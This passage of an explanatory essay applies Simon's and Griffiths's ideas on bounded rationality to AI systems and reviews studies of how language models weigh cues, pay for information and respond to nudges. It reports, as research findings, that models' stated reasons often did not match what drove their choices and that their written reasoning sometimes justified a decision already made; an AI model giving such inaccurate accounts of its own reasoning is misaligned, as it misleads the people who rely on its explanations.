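Herbert Simon's 1956 article *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment* explains why two decision-makers in the same place may have different environments. For Simon, an organism's environment is only the part of its surroundings that matters given what it needs and can perceive.

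His example is a creature whose only need is food. It wanders over a bare surface with scattered heaps of food and can see only a few moves ahead. Suppose a share $p$ of all points have food, $d$ paths lead on from each point, and the creature can see $v$ moves ahead. Each move then brings $d^v$ new points into view. If the creature can survive for $H$ moves between meals, it has $H - v$ moves in which to spot food and still reach it. The probability that it starves is

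$$(1-p)^{(H-v)\,d^v}.$$

Suppose one point in 10,000 has food, ten paths lead from each point, and a creature can store enough energy for 100 moves. The probability that it starves before its next meal is about 0.00006 if it can see three moves ahead, but 0.38 if it can see only two. The creature that sees three moves ahead can safely wander at random until it sees food, while the other needs a better way to search, even though the food is in the same places. A creature that doesn't eat this food can ignore where it is.

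A person and an AI system can likewise look at the same houses or patients and be in different environments in Simon's sense. They may differ in several ways that affect which rule suits them:

- **Sample size.** An AI system can learn from millions of cases, so it has less reason to avoid estimating cue weights.
- **Number of cues.** A program can read hundreds of facts about each option. This makes dominance rarer, so the weights matter more, but there are also more of them to estimate.
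- **Price per lookup.** A cue may be free for one of them and expensive for the other. A doctor notices at a glance that a patient is pale, whereas a program may need someone to take and upload a photograph.
- **Speed.** A program can compare many options in the time a person needs to read one description, so time pressure affects it less. If the decisive cue is a laboratory result that takes two days, both have to wait.
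- **Copying.** Once one system has learned a complicated set of weights, its developers can copy them to a million others. Each person has to learn a rule from experience or from other people.

Tom Griffiths generalizes from differences like these in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020). He argues that limits on time, computation and communication shaped human intelligence. People have one lifetime to learn in, one brain to think with, and no way to copy its contents into another brain. In his account, this is why they learn from few examples, choose carefully what to think about, and pass on knowledge through language and teaching. AI systems can train on many lifetimes' worth of data, run on more processors and share what they have learned directly, so there is less reason to expect them to think like people.

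Limits on examples, computation and communication can each favour simple rules. Weights are hard to estimate from few examples. Limited computation encourages a person to stop early. Limited communication favours rules that are easy to teach, such as "check the blood pressure first, then the age", over a list of ten weights. An AI system without these limits would have none of these reasons to adopt a human heuristic, although it might still adopt one that is more accurate than the alternatives.

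### AI systems pay for information too

Griffiths's contrast is weaker for AI agents, which act in several steps and use tools such as search engines. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) points out that every extra step an agent takes adds to its operating costs, the user's waiting time and the demands on the user. Providers also charge for tokens, the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, so thinking for longer costs money even if the agent looks nothing up.

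In one of their tasks, a language model can answer a factual question directly or first retrieve a relevant document. Let $p_{\text{direct}}$ and $p_{\text{lookup}}$ be its chances of being right without and with the document. A lookup multiplies the reward for a correct answer by $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1. The model should retrieve the document when

$$\gamma\, p_{\text{lookup}} \geq p_{\text{direct}}.$$

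If the model is right 90% of the time with the document and $\gamma$ is 0.8, it should retrieve the document only when its chance of answering correctly without it is 72% or less. If the lookup takes fewer resources and $\gamma$ is 0.95, the threshold rises to 85.5%.

Agents did not balance these costs well by default. Ding and colleagues note that many follow a fixed routine, such as always reading a program's existing code first. In the question task, a model's stated confidence was also a poor predictor of whether it would be right. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.618 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a statistical correction reduced it to 0.029. Agents made better trade-offs between cost and accuracy when the researchers gave them explicit estimates of the relevant probabilities. Even a fairly small model, Qwen3-8B, could follow the best policy in a simplified task where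 it chose between checking boxes for a prize and guessing.

These results only partly support the reply to Griffiths. AI agents do have to spend resources to get information, and they can reason about this. But the agents also failed to learn the best behaviour from a reward that accounted for the resources used by lookups. In another task, they had to read a data file without being told its format. They could guess the format from the file's name, test it before running any code, or run code and see whether it worked. Training by trial and error did not teach them when to test and when to guess, and they did better when a separate program estimated the likely format for them. A reward that accounts for the resources needed to get information may therefore not be enough to produce a rule suited to those demands.

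Engineers can also design a system to compare how much each possible query is likely to reveal with what it costs. *The Curious Language Model* (2025) describes one such method, which collected more relevant information at a lower total cost than other methods in simulations.

People and AI agents may still leave out different cues to save effort, time or money. A person can read a figure on the screen with almost no effort, but recalling one is harder. An agent can easily use a figure already in its instructions, while a web search takes time and money. Both might use one-reason rules when cues are hard to get and weighted sums when they are easy to get, but behave differently in the same task.

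### Which rule do language models follow?

Early studies of language models often tested for human biases rather than for strategies that combine cues. In *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?*, Suri, Slater and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 think of a random number, either between 10 and 20 or between 100 and 200, and then estimate how many books a bartender owned. Its average estimate was 21 after the lower range and 106 after the higher one. People's averages were 23 and 81. This effect, called anchoring, belongs to the heuristics-and-biases tradition, and the task has no set of cues to rank or add up. *Humanlike Cognitive Patterns as Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models* (Tang and Kejriwal, 2024) lists six studies of how language models make decisions. All six examined biases or economic consistency, not take-the-best, tallying or weighted sums.

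The most direct test is *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026), which asked four language models to choose between two drugs, two public policies or two pieces of software. Each option was rated low, medium or high on four attributes, which for drugs were efficacy, safety, durability and how well patients keep taking them. Each option was better than the other on at least one attribute, so every choice involved a trade-off. The models were GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, each run with and without extended reasoning.

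Freedman and Toni fitted a weighted sum to each model's choices on 400 problems and used it to predict that model's choices on 100 new ones. They compared the weighted sum with two simpler rules.

| Rule | Correctly predicted choices |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum with fitted weights | 80.4% |
| Adding up the ratings with equal weights | 69.2% |
| Counting the attributes that favour each option | 63.4% |

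The weighted sum did well given how inconsistent the models were. When the researchers repeated a problem or changed the order of the options and attributes, two answers from the same model agreed about 73% of the time. At that rate, a rule that gives one fixed answer to each problem could predict at most about 84% of the choices. The two simpler rules also often end in a tie and can then only guess. Even so, the models clearly gave some attributes more weight than others, which counts against tallying.

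Freedman and Toni did not test take-the-best, but the weights they report are informative. With three-level ratings, an option can lead by one level on the top attribute and trail by two levels on each of the others. To make the same choices as take-the-best in every case, a weighted sum therefore needs a top weight more than twice as large as the other three together, or over two-thirds of the total. In the two cases for which they list all the weights, the shares were much more even:

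| Model and task | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, policies | 40% | 22% | 22% | 16% |
| Ministral-3-14B, software | 38% | 28% | 20% | 14% |

In both cases, a one-level lead on the second and third attributes together outweighs a one-level lead on the first. The Gini coefficients are about 0.18 and 0.21, far below the 0.75 of a rule that uses only one attribute. So neither model is likely to have followed take-the-best with a fixed order of attributes. A model that used one attribute at a time but kept changing which one could still produce weights like these.

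People also tend to use weighted sums when they can see all the cues without penalty, so people and language models seem alike in this setting, but not because they share a heuristic. The test provides little evidence about whether the models adapt, because its problems had no correct answers to learn from and the models faced no penalty for looking at an attribute.

Asking a model which attribute it used is an unreliable shortcut. The attribute a model named as most important matched the one that contributed most to the fitted choice only 61% of the time. In 314 cases where the two differed, Freedman and Toni removed each in turn. Removing the attribute from the fitted rule changed the model's choice in 59% of cases, compared with 36% for the attribute the model had named.

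### When a language model has to recall the cues

Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, gave language models a task much like the German city problem. The models had to say which of two cities had more inhabitants, which of two rivers was longer, and so on for ten kinds of quantity. The researchers also asked the models for each number separately, so they could check whether a model's choice agreed with its own figures.

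The models often chose against their own figures, although following them would have been more accurate. Three other cues influenced the choices: how well known each item was, how closely its name was associated with words like "longest", and which item the question named first. For the smallest models, a simple formula based on these cues predicted the choices better than the models' own figures did.

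Preferring the better-known item resembles the human rule of choosing the city one has heard of, and it has some basis in the environment, since famous mountains tend to be high. The order of the names had the strongest effect of the three cues, but it carried no information because the researchers asked about every pair in both orders. Preferring a position is therefore a simple rule that the models did not get from the structure of the problem. One small model, Qwen3-1.7B, was nearly twice as likely to be right when the larger item was in the position it preferred.

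The larger models used their knowledge more selectively. Those with 32 billion parameters tended to rely on their own figures when these were accurate or far apart, and on the other cues when the figures were unreliable. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters showed this pattern much less. Lehmann and colleagues conclude that the larger models did better because they chose between strategies more effectively, not because they always knew more. Ecological rationality predicts this kind of adaptation, although the study describes when each strategy occurred and does not show what caused the models to switch.

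Letting the Qwen models reason in writing before they answered raised their accuracy by 5 to 9 percentage points and made their choices agree more often with their own figures. This loosely parallels how people think. Retrieving facts from memory takes effort for a person and extra text for a language model, and both may rely more on easy cues when they skip it. But the written reasoning didn't always work as retrieval, because in some cases the model seemed to decide first and then produce figures that supported its choice.

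Because language models learn from human text, any shortcut they share with people could be imitation and not a response to the same environment.

### Do language models respond to prices?

In *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025) tested eight language models in a game that people had already played. The player chooses one of several baskets, which contain different numbers of each prize. The player knows how many points each prize is worth but must spend points, usually 2, to see how many of that prize a basket contains. A basket's value is a weighted sum in which the points are the weights and the hidden numbers are the cue values.

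With five prizes and five baskets, uncovering everything costs 50 points. A basket chosen at random is worth 150 points on average, so a player who uncovers everything has to find one worth more than 200 to do better than a player who looks at nothing. These are some of the average scores after paying for information:

| Player | Points |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 143.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 146.5 |
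| Random choice without looking | 150.0 |
| o3-Mini | 158.9 |
| People | 160.9 |
| GPT-4o | 162.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 163.0 |
| Best possible play | 183.6 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo almost always chose without uncovering any numbers. GPT-4o Mini uncovered far too many, often in multiples of five, which suggests that it was opening whole rows or columns. The best models earned about as much as people, but without examples of human play, every model differed significantly from people in how many numbers it uncovered. Such examples brought some models, including GPT-4o and o3-Mini, closer to people.

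The models behaved differently in the half of the rounds where the game suggested the basket with the most prizes, ignoring how many points each prize was worth. Four models then had exactly the same average score, 179.5, as expected if they accepted the suggestion every time. People averaged 174.9. The suggestion was a good free cue in this game, and relying on it saved the cost of searching. However, Cherep and colleagues found that such changes in presentation influenced the models much more than people, so the models might also follow a worse suggestion.

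In another version of the game, uncovering the numbers for one randomly chosen prize cost 1 point instead of 3. Gemini 1.5 Pro uncovered about as many numbers as people did, while Claude 3 Haiku's searches hardly overlapped with theirs. The researchers didn't classify the players' choices as take-the-best, tallying or weighted sums, so the results don't show whether any model changed its rule because the price changed. All of these models are much weaker than the best systems of late 2026.

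Few studies have tested the argument directly. Freedman and Toni compared these rules when information was free. Cherep and colleagues charged for information but didn't compare the rules. *Free Energy Heuristics* proposes testing for less-is-more effects in language models by limiting the length of their written reasoning and counting each step as a cue. Steps are a doubtful measure of cues, because a model can combine several cues in one step or use several steps for a single cue.

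A better test would hide each cue behind a tool call with a known price, as the share-trading experiments did for people. Researchers would also need a way to measure the rule that a model uses. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (2026) places take-the-best, tallying and the weighted sum on a single spectrum. One way to construct such a spectrum is to raise every cue's validity $v_i$ to a power $k$ and use the result as its weight:

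$$w_i = v_i^{\,k}.$$

With $k = 0$ all the weights are equal, which gives tallying, and with $k = 1$ the weights are the validities. A large enough $k$ makes the weights noncompensatory, so with yes-or-no cues the choices match those of take-the-best. For the two invented cities described at the beginning, $k = 0$ reproduces the tie and $k = 1$ reproduces the choice of B, while $k = 9$ selects A, by 0.43 to 0.39.

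The value of $k$ describes only the choices, so the researchers would also have to record which cues the model bought. In the example with three cues, suppose each cue costs 1% of the value of a correct choice. A model that responds well to prices should then buy a second cue, and a third if the first two disagree. If each cue costs 3%, it should stop after the first.
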